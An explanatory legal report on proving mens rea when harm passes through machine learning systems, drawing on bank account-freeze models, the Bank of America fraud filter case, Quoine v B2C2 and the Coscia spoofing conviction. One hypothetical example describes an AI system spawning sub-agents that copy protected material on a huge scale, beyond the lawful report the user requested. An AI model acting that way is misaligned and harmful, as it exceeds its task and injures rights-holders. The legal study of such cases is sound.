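# Proving intent in law when decisions pass through machine learning systems

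## What intent, knowledge and recklessness mean, and where a model enters the chain

Many legal wrongs depend on what a person had in mind as well as on what the person did. Someone who causes a death may have committed murder, manslaughter or no crime at all, and the difference can lie entirely in what that person wanted, knew or noticed. The mental state, or mens rea, is what the law requires a defendant to have intended, known or risked. Proving it requires inference even in simple cases, because nobody can observe another person's thoughts.

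An ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer, whereas a machine learning model gets its behaviour from past examples. Banks use such models to freeze accounts, employers to sort job applicants, and armies to pick out targets. When one of these systems harms somebody and the case requires proof of intent, the claimant or prosecutor has to reconstruct a state of mind from the records people left while building, setting up and running the system. The difficulty depends on which mental state the case requires and where in the process people made decisions.

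### The ladder of mental states

American criminal lawyers usually start from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1962 for legislatures to adopt. Most states now use its classification of mental states, according to the institute's site, The ALI Adviser. Section 2.02(2) lists four mental states in descending order of blame, and driving a car can illustrate all of them. Justice Elena Kagan gave examples of the first three in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court sentencing case.

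A person acts with purpose when the result is his "conscious object", as when a driver steers at a neighbour because he wants to hit him. A person acts with knowledge when he is aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not he wants it. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps going, knowing he will hit the pedestrian even though he would prefer a clear road. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who speeds through a crowded area may be reckless even if the chance of hitting anyone is far below one half. A negligent person runs the same kind of risk without noticing it, when a reasonable person would have noticed. An example is a driver who reverses fast out of a school car park without checking the mirror or thinking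 about children.

A person can act with purpose even when the outcome is unlikely, whereas knowledge depends on how likely the outcome is. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) cites a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, under which an agent intends an outcome if he wants it, believes that his act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. A sniper who has a one-in-ten chance of hitting his target therefore still acts with purpose. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a later case about threatening Facebook messages, Kagan called purpose "the hardest to prove" (Ballotpedia), so a lawyer has good reason not to try to prove a more demanding mental state than the claim requires.

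Under the code, proof of a higher mental state satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs only recklessness can win by proving knowledge. Where a statute names no mental state, purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough, but negligence is not. For anyone working from documents, the boundary between recklessness and negligence probably deserves the most attention. The risk can be identical in both, and the only difference is whether the defendant saw it, so a single email warning of the danger may turn a negligence case into a recklessness case.

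The code also defines knowledge differently for circumstances and results. A person knows a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, and knows a result if they are aware that it is practically certain. For example, a bank employee might know that a particular customer is honest, or that a new rule will lock honest customers out. Quite different documents would prove each kind of knowledge.

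English law has a concept similar to the code's "knowledge", called oblique intent, where a person intends a result without wanting it. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a father had thrown his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, and the prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously. The House of Lords' test is whether the result was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and whether the defendant appreciated that it was. The trial judge had told the jury that awareness of a "substantial risk" would be enough. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

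Civil-law systems such as Germany's treat dolus eventualis as a form of intent. It applies when a person sees that harm may well follow and accepts that possibility. An American lawyer would call much of this recklessness. Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true, and American courts generally treat it as knowledge.

Civil claims use their own terms for states of mind. Fraud requires scienter, which in American securities law means an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most federal appeals courts also accept some forms of recklessness as scienter. A defendant, such as an employer or landlord, has discriminatory intent if they treated someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, even if they felt no hatred. Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, require "malice,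 fraud or oppression" in California, as a Sonoma County Superior Court ruling restates the rule. Malice there includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights, so a claimant can prove it without showing that the defendant wanted to hurt anyone.

### Inference and standards of proof

Defendants seldom admit to a guilty mind, and courts have always inferred it from conduct and documents. In England, the House of Lords in 1960 treated a defendant as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. Under that section, a jury need not infer that a person intended or foresaw a result merely because it was the natural and probable consequence of his acts. The jury must decide the point on all the evidence, drawing whatever inferences seem proper.

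American judges use the weather to explain circumstantial evidence to jurors. If the pavement was dry when you went to sleep and wet when you woke, you can infer that it rained. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island told jurors that the law makes no distinction in weight between this kind of evidence and seeing the rain fall. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, considered the case of a Texas police chief whom a jury had convicted of conspiring to have his wife's car destroyed for the insurance money. He argued that the government had failed to prove any agreement. Judge Willett conceded that the evidence was circumstantial but did not consider that a defect.

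Plaintiffs can also prove discrimination without direct evidence. A woman named Costa sued a casino that had fired her, and the trial judge told jurors to find for her if sex was a motivating factor, even alongside lawful ones (Oyez, 2002). The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2003 that plaintiffs in such mixed-motive cases need no direct evidence of discrimination to reach a jury, as the law firm Anderson Kill reported at the time. A claimant against a company that uses a hiring model therefore does not need a memo admitting bias to reach a jury.

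How strong the inference must be depends on the kind of case. Prosecutors must prove every element, including the mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt. Civil claimants usually have to meet only the preponderance standard, meaning more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) that a more demanding civil standard, such as clear and convincing evidence, is an exception that needs a special basis, for instance in a statute. California's punitive damages statute requires clear and convincing evidence. If a memo persuades jurors only that a manager probably knew of a danger, that is enough to prove knowledge under the usual civil standard, but not in a criminal case, and likely not for punitive damages in California.

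### One frozen account, step by step

A model's developer builds it, its deployer puts it to work on other people, and its user gives it a particular task. If a bank uses a learned model to catch payment fraud and automatically freezes suspect accounts, the bank is the deployer. The developer might be a software vendor or the bank itself. There may be no user, since the system runs by itself.

The work starts with giving each past transaction a training label, "fraud" or "legitimate", which the model learns to predict. Investigators may have supplied some labels case by case, but somebody has to adopt a rule for the rest. If the team labels every unresolved dispute as fraud, for example, the model will tend to give high scores to customers who resemble people with unresolved disputes. The records from this stage are the data set, the written labelling instructions and any messages the team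 exchanged about hard cases.

Engineers then choose the inputs, such as amount, hour, device and location, and an objective, the quantity that training reduces. They might count a missed fraud as ten times worse than a false alarm. A training procedure automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce that quantity. Nobody picks any of those numbers or could easily explain what one of them does. People leave behind code, design documents, training settings and sometimes a validation record, which shows the error rates they measured before or during use.

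Once the system is live, the model gives every case a score, which people often read as a probability. Suppose a customer who has just moved house and bought a new phone sends a large transfer at two in the morning, and the model scores it 0.93. No person decides anything at this point, and the only record is whatever the system stores about the score, the inputs and the version of the model.

A score of 0.93 has an effect only if it reaches the threshold, the score at which the system acts. People choose the threshold, and a manager can change it without retraining the model. Suppose that a risk committee sets it at 0.90, and that in a typical month 5,000 accounts score above it, with an average score of 0.96. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, about 4 per cent of those accounts, or 200 a month, are false positives, meaning that the system acts on them when it should not. A threshold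 of 0.99 would cut that to 50 at most but let more thieves through. The committee's minutes, any forecast its members saw and the change history of the threshold are all relevant to what risk they accepted.

Someone also decided what happens above the threshold. The bank could hold the payment, text the customer or lock the whole account. The written policy, the software configuration and the letter sent afterwards show which it chose, and perhaps who approved it.

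A log is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions, and of changes made to the system. Engineers decide what the log includes and how long to keep it, and they may be thinking about storage costs without considering a trial. If the log records only that the freeze happened and when, nobody can later recover the score, or rerun the case with one input changed to see whether the outcome changes.

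Crossing the threshold raises a flag, and an analyst may then review the case before the freeze takes effect, after it, or only once the customer complains. Case notes, the time spent on each flag and the share of flags that analysts overturn are all dated records. A bank that did not know in March how often it froze honest customers' accounts may know by June, after three months of complaints. If it then leaves the threshold alone, its position on the ladder of recklessness, knowledge and intent may have changed even though the software is the same.

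### A real filter in court

Evidence in litigation against Bank of America illustrates part of this chain, although the bank's software applied a fixed rule, not a learned model. During the pandemic the bank paid California's unemployment benefits on prepaid cards, which thieves targeted heavily. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025) describes what followed, with some details redacted. The bank's financial-crime and security teams developed a "Claim Fraud Filter" in late summer 2020. The bank approved it in late September and ran it from 28 September until 8 June 2021. The disputed part caught any report of an unauthorised cash-machine withdrawal. The software denied the claim, sent a form letter and, for part of that period, froze the account. The bank also applied the filter retroactively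 to claims it had already investigated and decided in the cardholder's favour. In a declaration, it acknowledged that no fraud strategy catches only fraud and that honest cardholders might suffer inconvenience.

The parties assigned different levels of fault to these facts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, stated in *Bank of America, N.A.* (2022) that the bank relied solely on a filter that it "knew or should have known" would give wrong results. That wording covers both knowledge and negligence, so the regulator did not have to choose between them. According to JD Supra, the bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid $100 million to the bureau and $125 million to a second regulator.

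The cardholders also allege malice or oppression, and want punitive damages. In August 2026 Judge Gonzalo Curiel let that claim go to trial, finding "genuine issues of fact whether BANA [Bank of America] acted with malice or oppression" when it adopted the filter. The quotation comes from Altshuler Berzon's *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), a notice by the cardholders' lawyers, but Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026) reports the same outcome. The ruling means only that a jury could decide either way.

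According to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, the bank says it has fully compensated everyone in the class and that testimony from its top executives confirmed there was no evidence to meet the "extremely high standard" for punitive damages. The bank had tried to block some of that testimony, as Law360's *BofA Still Can't Block Exec Depositions In COVID Fraud MDL* (2025) reports, but the judge allowed it only for the punitive claim. The bank also objects that the classes include criminals, so the two sides disagree about which denials were false positives.

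### What a learned model changes

The people who approved that filter could tell in advance whom it would catch because it was a fixed rule, but the imaginary bank's committee could not do this with its model. The harmful choice in a given case may be one that no person made or foresaw, even though people made all the choices around it. Nobody decided to freeze the account of the customer with the new phone, or that a new phone, a recent move and a late transfer together indicate fraud. But identifiable people chose the labels, the penalty for each kind of error, the threshold, freezing as the response to a flag, and the amount of human checking.

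Whether any of them "knew" depends partly on how one describes the result. No one knew that this customer would lose access to her money, but committee members who had read and trusted a forecast like the one above knew that around 200 honest customers a month would.

The report therefore turns next to whose state of mind counts, and to the view of some writers that intent tests fail altogether when a model is opaque. It then covers the evidence by type of record, roughly in the order of the chain, starting with labels and design documents, then threshold settings, then flags and review files. Prompts and transcripts follow, for systems that take instructions from a user, and then tests on the model itself. Insider testimony comes next, mainly about military targeting, where the International Criminal Court applies its own mental element. The last two topics are how claimants get such records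 into court and what logs would have to record for intent to stay provable.

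## Whose state of mind counts when software makes the decision

The customer with the new phone has nobody obvious to accuse. The bank's engineers had never heard of her, the risk committee chose a threshold without thinking about her case, and the model has no mind for a court to examine. Judges and legal scholars have suggested looking at the programmer, the company as a whole, or the system's design and behaviour. Some would stop asking about intent in such cases. Much of this writing responds to a worry that claimants usually can't prove intent when a model is opaque.

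### When nobody can explain the model

Bathaee (2018) discusses that worry at length in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. Here, a black box is a system whose decisions people can neither fully understand nor predict. Experts can probe a "weak" black box to get a rough ranking of which inputs matter to it, but they cannot do this with a "strong" one.

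The article's main example is a trading program. A developer gives a neural network share prices, news feeds and a Twitter account, and sets it the goal of making a profit. Within months it is profitable. It places many orders and quickly withdraws some of them, and it has learned to retweet news stories before and after it trades. One day a share it often trades crashes within seconds, and the program profits from the crash. Investors sue for market manipulation, alleging phantom orders and false statements. The developer replies that he never designed the program to do either and cannot tell what part these tactics play in its strategy. The claim requires scienter, and Bathaee thinks there would almost never be liability on such facts. Failing to forbid the tactics would probably be negligence, which isn't enough to prove scienter.

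An older case shows the kind of evidence the investors lack. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the first criminal conviction for spoofing by high-speed trading software. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel. Coscia's program followed ordinary written rules, and its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for it to act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Nobody writes such rules into a neural network, so there may be no programmer who can testify to writing them.

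Bathaee finds the same problem in other intent tests. Some concern the reasons for a decision. For example, a bank might sell mortgage securities using a model's valuations of the houses. American securities law treats a valuation as an opinion, so the bank is largely safe if it sincerely believed the figure and disclosed whatever investors needed to avoid being misled by it. An investor who suspects that the model neglected floor area would find that very hard to prove. Other tests decide whether a claim can proceed. Someone who alleges that a government agency's model discriminates may need evidence of discriminatory intent before a court will scrutinise the agency closely, and so may never get to examine the model.

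Bathaee proposes a sliding scale based on how closely people supervise the system and how transparent it is. Ordinary intent tests would still apply where people supervise a system they can understand. If they supervise a black box, their readiness to rely on it would be evidence of their state of mind. Courts would treat a company that leaves a transparent system to run by itself like an employer who supervises an employee carelessly. If the system is both opaque and unsupervised, whoever built or used it would bear the risk of what it does. Claims that now require proof of intent could then succeed on evidence of negligence when they involve autonomous systems.

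People can know what a system does without understanding why, so it doesn't follow, as Bathaee infers, that we can learn little about the intentions of the people around a model because nobody can say why it retweeted a story. The bank's committee in the earlier example could know that it was freezing about 200 honest customers a month without being able to explain a single score. Bathaee partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a trader whose program frequently places and cancels orders may come to suspect spoofing, and may be wilfully blind if he then neither monitors nor limits it. The developer's defence is therefore good at first but weakens as he reads more reports of the program's orders.

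But the concession allows proof only of knowledge and recklessness. One American court has required a defendant in a commodities manipulation case to have had the "purpose or conscious object" of moving a price, and a developer who noticed the cancelled orders and did nothing does not clearly meet that standard. Bathaee's claim is therefore most convincing for wrongs defined by purpose, and for harm that happens before anyone could notice a pattern.

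### The programmer

The best-known judgment on whose knowledge counts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software that needed very little human help. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match, so the program could no longer fetch outside market prices. That program had placed most of the orders on the exchange, so the number of available offers gradually fell. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed Ether could no longer cover their loans, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer.

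B2C2 offered the best available price, about 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. The market rate was around 0.04, so the customers paid roughly 250 times the going price. In 13 trades B2C2 received more than 3,000 Bitcoin for about 309 Ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written nearly all of its software, had chosen 10 Bitcoin as a fallback price because the program worked out its prices from other people's offers and would otherwise have stopped when there were none. Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine under which a court can undo a contract if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened.

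The majority held that when deterministic programs make a contract, the programmer's knowledge is what matters. The judges declined to consider how the traders would have reacted in a face-to-face meeting, because no such meeting took place and both sides had agreed to let software trade for them. A programmer can be liable without having foreseen the exact mistake if he wrote the program knowing that only a mistaken person would ever accept its offer, and meant to take advantage. His knowledge counts from the time of programming until the contract is made, so someone who learns of a problem later and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when he wrote the code.

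Boonen had foreseen that the list of offers might become empty, but he thought a trade at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered customers trading with borrowed money. The trial judge found that he had been opportunistic but had no sinister motive, and the appeal judges agreed. Quoine pointed to an email he sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The judges replied that the email showed only his state of mind after the trades, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way.

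The ruling's meaning for learned models is less clear. The majority defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input. Read literally, that covers many learned models, including the bank's, which would presumably score the customer's transfer at 0.93 every time. But the reasoning depends on the further point that B2C2's software would do "just what it was programmed to do". Boonen could explain the price of 10 Bitcoin because he had typed it in, whereas no engineer at the bank typed in 0.93. As SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020) points out, a learned system may also have several programmers and a long development process, so that no individual can fully explain it. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* treats the question of whose mental state matters when such a system makes a contract with no person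 involved as an open problem.

The majority's approach may hold up better than this suggests, because the judges asked what type of mistake the programmer had in mind, and over what period. If an engineer learns from testing that a pricing model makes most of its profit from customers who have misread the offer, and leaves it running for that reason, her position is close to that of the guilty programmer the judges described, even though she cannot explain any particular price. It is harder to decide who counts as the "programmer". At the bank, one team wrote the labelling rule, another chose the objective, a committee set the threshold and a manager approved the account freeze, and each may know something the others don't.

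Lord Mance dissented. According to SCL, he would have asked whether a reasonable and honest trader would have concluded that a fundamental error had taken place, instead of examining the programmer's state of mind. This test works equally well for any software, because the judge only needs to look at the market and the price. But showing that a reasonable trader would have realised there was an error does not show that anyone at B2C2 did, so the test would not prove actual knowledge where a claim requires it.

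In *Warner-Lambert v Generics* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered a patent on making the drug pregabalin for treating pain. Other companies could lawfully make the same drug for epilepsy, so whether they infringed the patent depended on what they were making it for. Lord Briggs thought answering that question had to involve the manufacturer's state of mind, even if its factory was staffed entirely by robots. He wrote that judges know how to find the governing mind of a corporation and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots".

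He did not explain how, and the remark was not needed to decide the case. Infringement was no longer an issue by then, according to Mondaq's *Pain for Warner-Lambert*. His account of the evidence is more useful. He wrote that what a person or company intended is a question of fact, just like the state of someone's digestion. A judge could infer intent from the packaging, from a manufacturer flooding the market with more pills than epilepsy patients could use, from an internal document showing that the label was a charade, or from a decision not to enquire into something suspicious. A company with a robot factory would leave all of that evidence too.

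### The organisation

Since no single employee may know enough, claimants often try to prove what the company knew. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) describes two main ways of attributing a state of mind to a company. Under the identification doctrine, the company has the state of mind of its "directing mind and will", which generally means very senior people. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can combine what different employees know. In the standard American example, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the appeals court accepted that jurors could treat the bank as knowing what its employees collectively knew.

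Collective knowledge would help the customer with the frozen account. Suppose a data scientist knows that the model tends to mistake people who have just moved house for thieves, the complaints team knows that honest people are losing access to their money, and the committee knows how many accounts the bank freezes. Together they know that the bank regularly locks out honest customers who have moved house. But perhaps none of them has realized this, and it is hard to see how a company could consciously disregard a risk that nobody in it had noticed. Combining what different employees know looks defensible for proving knowledge of a fact, but much less so for proving recklessness or purpose, which involve some attitude to the fact.

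Two legal scholars have tried to meet this objection by locating the company's state of mind in its systems. Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality" holds that a company's intentions show in the systems of conduct it adopts and operates. If the bank keeps using a procedure that predictably locks people out, one can ask what the procedure is for without first finding a guilty employee. Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), draws on the philosophical theory that a notebook can form part of a forgetful person's memory. On his account, a company's algorithms could likewise form part of its mind.

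This creates an odd problem of its own. The bank's model may have picked up a link between moving house and fraud that is buried in millions of numbers, and no employee could find it by reading them. It would be strange to hold that the bank therefore knew about it. Perrier's answer is to count only what a company could find out quickly and reliably. For any method of establishing a fact, the paper defines a score

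$$s = \frac{1}{1 + T/\tau}\,(1 - \varepsilon)$$

where $T$ is the expected cost of the search, $\tau$ is a reference time for that kind of question and $\varepsilon$ is the total error rate. Suppose the bank could count its wrongly frozen customers with a one-hour search, the reference time is nine hours and the search has an error rate of 10 per cent. The score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The company's overall score for a fact is that of its best available method, and if that exceeds a threshold suited to the case, the company had the capacity to know.

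Perrier then matches the score to the traditional mental states. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a good enough search. If it could have run one, it has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids an easy and reliable check on something it already suspects. In one example, a regulator warns a financial firm about payment patterns that suggest sanctions evasion. A query taking a few seconds would find them, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new checks until the next audit.

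A company meets the test for recklessness if it uses a system despite a validation record showing a score far below what the matter requires. Perrier's example is a self-driving car company that sends its vehicles out in snow, knowing that it validated the model only on data from sunny weather and that the model made many errors in simulated winter conditions.

The example is persuasive, but mostly because of the word "knowing". The formula has no term for whether anybody read the record. Perrier also suggests that using a high-stakes system without any validation is evidence of recklessness, yet classes a company that never tests its medical model on different groups of patients as merely negligent. The law separates recklessness from negligence by whether someone saw the risk, which the score doesn't measure. The score also combines speed with accuracy, so a slow but accurate system could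 count as reckless. Perrier lists an unacceptably long running time as one possible cause of a dangerously low score.

The score seems more useful as evidence than as a definition. A manager who claims that nobody could have known about the frozen accounts has a weaker case if an expert can show that finding out would have taken an hour. That shows what the company could have known, but the claimant would still need an email, meeting minutes or a witness to show that somebody actually suspected it. Even this use depends on someone setting the thresholds, which Perrier leaves to future research on regulators' guidance and enforcement.

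### What the system was built to do, and what it did

Another approach starts from the system's behaviour. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that lawyers have never really used intent to describe someone's inner life. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. When an automated system makes a contract today, the decision to deploy it supplies the necessary intent, even if no person reviews the deal. Companies, too, can commit crimes although they have no minds. For Gervais and Nay, the practical question is when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and which person or company should then answer for it. They also tested whether AI agents would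 keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures, and whether they would come up with negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use three observable features of a system as stand-ins for what they would normally look for in a person. The goals the system pursues stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safeguards for the standard of care. A diagram of the links between developers, deployers, users and AI systems would then help a court decide how much blame each person deserves.

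Mukherjee and Chang's main example is an AI system that a user asks for a report on market trends. The system creates smaller agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. The user asked for something lawful, the developer can point out that the product has many legitimate uses, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to look past the system's independence to the human choices behind it, such as how it rewards success and which limits the developer left out.

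The danger is mistaking the machine's goal for a person's. The copying agents may have persistently sought out protected material, but the user wanted a report. Bathaee earlier made the same point, that an AI system's conduct may reveal nothing about what its designer or user intended. The analogy with contracts is also limited. It is fair to hold someone to a sale he appeared to make, since the buyer relied on appearances, but it would be much harder to justify imprisoning him for a purpose he only appeared to have. English criminal juries, for instance, must decide what the defendant actually intended or foresaw.

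Mukherjee and Chang would answer that their features are evidence about people, and that the method can clear a defendant as well as incriminate one. This is most convincing for safeguards, because somebody decides whether an agent may create other agents or must first ask permission, and that decision may leave a record. A system's goal is weaker evidence, since a model can acquire habits nobody wanted. Someone has to connect the goal to a person, for example through the objective in a design document or the user's instructions. Those instructions matter in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over an AI shopping agent. Researchers have also proposed formal tests for intention inside an algorithm, but those belong with the tests on the model itself.

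Courts that lack a way to trace responsibility may hold whoever was closest to the accident responsible. Mukherjee and Chang cite the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and later charged the safety driver, who had been behind the wheel.

### Doing without intent

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, consider the search for a mental state unnecessary. Gervais and Nay quote their essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), which compares AI programs to agents that have no intentions but "create risks of harm to people". When an entity lacks intentions, Ayres and Balkin write, the two basic options are to ascribe an intention to it anyway or to hold people to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. They favour the second. The customer would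 then ask whether a careful bank would have tested the model better, set a higher threshold or had someone review her case before freezing her account, and would not have to prove what anyone was thinking.

Gervais and Nay object that this gives up too early, since judges have inferred and imputed intent for centuries. Negligence also has a practical drawback for claimants, who must still show what a careful company would have done. That can require the same internal records as a claim based on knowledge.

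Strict liability removes that burden too, because the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Bathaee opposes it as a general rule for AI, arguing that it makes sense only if a developer can predict the harm well enough to prevent or insure against it, and that unpredictable liability would favour large companies over new ones. But an insurer needs only a reasonable estimate of how many customers will lose their accounts, not which ones, and the bank has that estimate. The objection is stronger for something like the trading program, whose developer had no idea that it could cause that sort of harm. Bathaee does accept a rule equivalent to strict liability when an autonomous system runs in a dangerous setting, such as a medical procedure. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, makes producers liable for defects without proof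 of fault.

California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has been in force since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

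The statute stops the bank from arguing that the model, not the bank, froze the account. It does not create strict liability or lower the mental state that a claim requires. A bank accused of malice can still argue that nobody foresaw the harm, and the developer of the trading program can still deny scienter. The statute also applies only to civil claims, so it has no direct effect on prosecutions.

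Criminal prosecutors are beginning to face the same choice between proving a company's state of mind and avoiding the need to. Florida opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2026. To convict the company of an existing offence that requires a guilty mind, prosecutors would have to attribute one to it. They might find an employee who knew of a specific danger, or ask a court to combine what several employees knew. In September the state's attorney general proposed criminal penalties for companies. Whether such a measure would make prosecution easier depends on its mental element. If it required knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors would face the same arguments about collective knowledge. If it required only negligence, or no fault at all, they could largely avoid those arguments, but they would be seeking a criminal conviction for conduct that normally leads only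 to compensation.

### What intent is for

The difference matters because compensation and punishment serve different purposes. Suppose one bank sets its threshold too low by mistake, and another does so to drive out customers from a poor neighbourhood. Under strict liability, both would owe the same compensation for the same frozen accounts. Most people would want to treat the second bank more harshly, and a court can do so because of the bank's state of mind. In *Woollin*, the case of the father who threw his baby son, the same act and the same death could be murder or manslaughter depending on what he realised would happen.

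A conviction also carries a stigma that an order to pay damages does not. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), which Gervais and Nay discuss, a man was convicted of stealing government property after he collected old bomb casings from a military practice range. He said he thought they were abandoned, and the Supreme Court held that theft requires criminal intent. A company has less to fear from a theft conviction because it cannot be imprisoned, but the people who run it may care a good deal about the stigma, and so may its customers.

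Finally, some wrongs are hard to define without reference to purpose. American copyright law bans technology "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of" getting round the digital locks on copyrighted works, but someone could write similar software to test whether the locks are secure. Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, is an even clearer case, because honest traders also cancel orders all the time. Coscia's order-to-fill ratio, which compares the orders a trader places with the ones that go through, was 1,600 per cent, against 91 per cent for other market participants. The ratio was strong evidence against him, but the offence lay in his intent to cancel the orders when he placed them. If legislators removed intent from the definition, they would have to set a maximum ratio instead. A program could then be trained to stay just below it, and an honest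 trader who changed his mind too often would break the law.

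## Training labels, objectives and design documents as evidence of purpose

To convict a spoofer, prosecutors must show what he intended when he placed his orders, and they can usefully start with what he asked his programmers to build. Anyone who builds a system has to state what it should achieve in terms others can act on. Managers write specifications for engineers and instructions for the people who label examples. Engineers write an objective for the training procedure, and chatbot developers write many of their instructions in ordinary English.

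Design records are relevant to proving purpose because they show what a system's makers counted as success, and the makers usually wrote them before anyone expected a lawsuit. For example, if a bank's engineers give wrongly frozen accounts no weight in the objective, the model will freeze accounts without regard to those errors, even if the bank promises fairness in its annual report.

### What the records are

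If the bank from the earlier example wants a model to find "risky" customers, its team must first decide what the model will predict, such as who will commit fraud, who will cost more to serve than they bring in, or who is likely to complain to the regulator. The team could call any of these "risk" in a presentation, but the label attached to each past customer shows which one it chose.

Labelling instructions and the objective carry the developers' choices into training. A specification, written before the system is built, describes what it should do. A change request is a later instruction to an engineer to alter the system, and it often includes a name, a date and a reason. Change requests can be especially useful to a claimant, who can compare the system before and after the change and ask what the change was for.

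For language models, the system prompt can also be evidence of purpose. It contains standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and users usually never see. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, so a company may go through dozens of versions.

With AI agents, the design also determines how long the system can pursue a goal by itself. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) point out in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that developers choose an agent's memory, depth of planning and access to tools. They propose scoring agents from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, including purpose and foresight, and averaging the scores, but have not yet tested this on real systems. A high average would suggest that the developers built a persistent agent, but a court would still need the agent's instructions to learn what they wanted it to pursue.

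### Coscia's decoy orders

*United States v. Coscia* is still the clearest example of a design brief proving purpose, although the software was not a learned model. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017) described the scheme in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the Chicago federal appeals court's opinion upholding the conviction.

Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper trading, the programs offered five contracts for sale at 32755, above the market price. They then placed large orders to buy at 32740, 32745 and 32750, the three price steps just below that offer. Demand seemed to be rising, and Coscia sold his five contracts at 32755.

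The programs then did the same thing in reverse. They placed an order to buy five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 for sale, first at 32770 and then at 32765, so that the price seemed to be falling. Coscia bought his five contracts one step below the price at which he had just sold, and the programs cancelled the large orders. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

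The cancellations alone did not prove spoofing, since, as Coscia pointed out, high-speed traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The programmer, Jeremiah Park, who gave the "decoy" testimony mentioned earlier, thought Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react, and he designed the large orders to avoid being filled. The program cancelled them after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order or any part of a large one was filled.

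The last of these conditions is the hardest to explain innocently. A trader who really wants to buy welcomes a seller, but Coscia's program cancelled its large buy orders when a seller turned up. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the regulator, had asked him in a deposition why the small orders had no similar rule. "That's just how it was programmed," he replied. At trial he said the small orders obviously carried less risk. His lawyer told the jury that the large orders were real and that other people could trade on them.

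The order statistics fitted Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Only 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of other high-speed traders' large orders.

The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. In upholding the verdict, Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing but that the evidence together allowed a rational jury to find it. He also distinguished Coscia's large orders, which he found Coscia never wanted to trade, from lawful conditional orders. Someone who places a stop-loss order, for example, wants to sell a holding if its price reaches a set level.

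The cancellation rules in the code did what Park said Coscia had asked for. They mattered as evidence because Park might have misremembered the conversation, and the statistics alone might fit a nervous trader who feared being caught with a large position.

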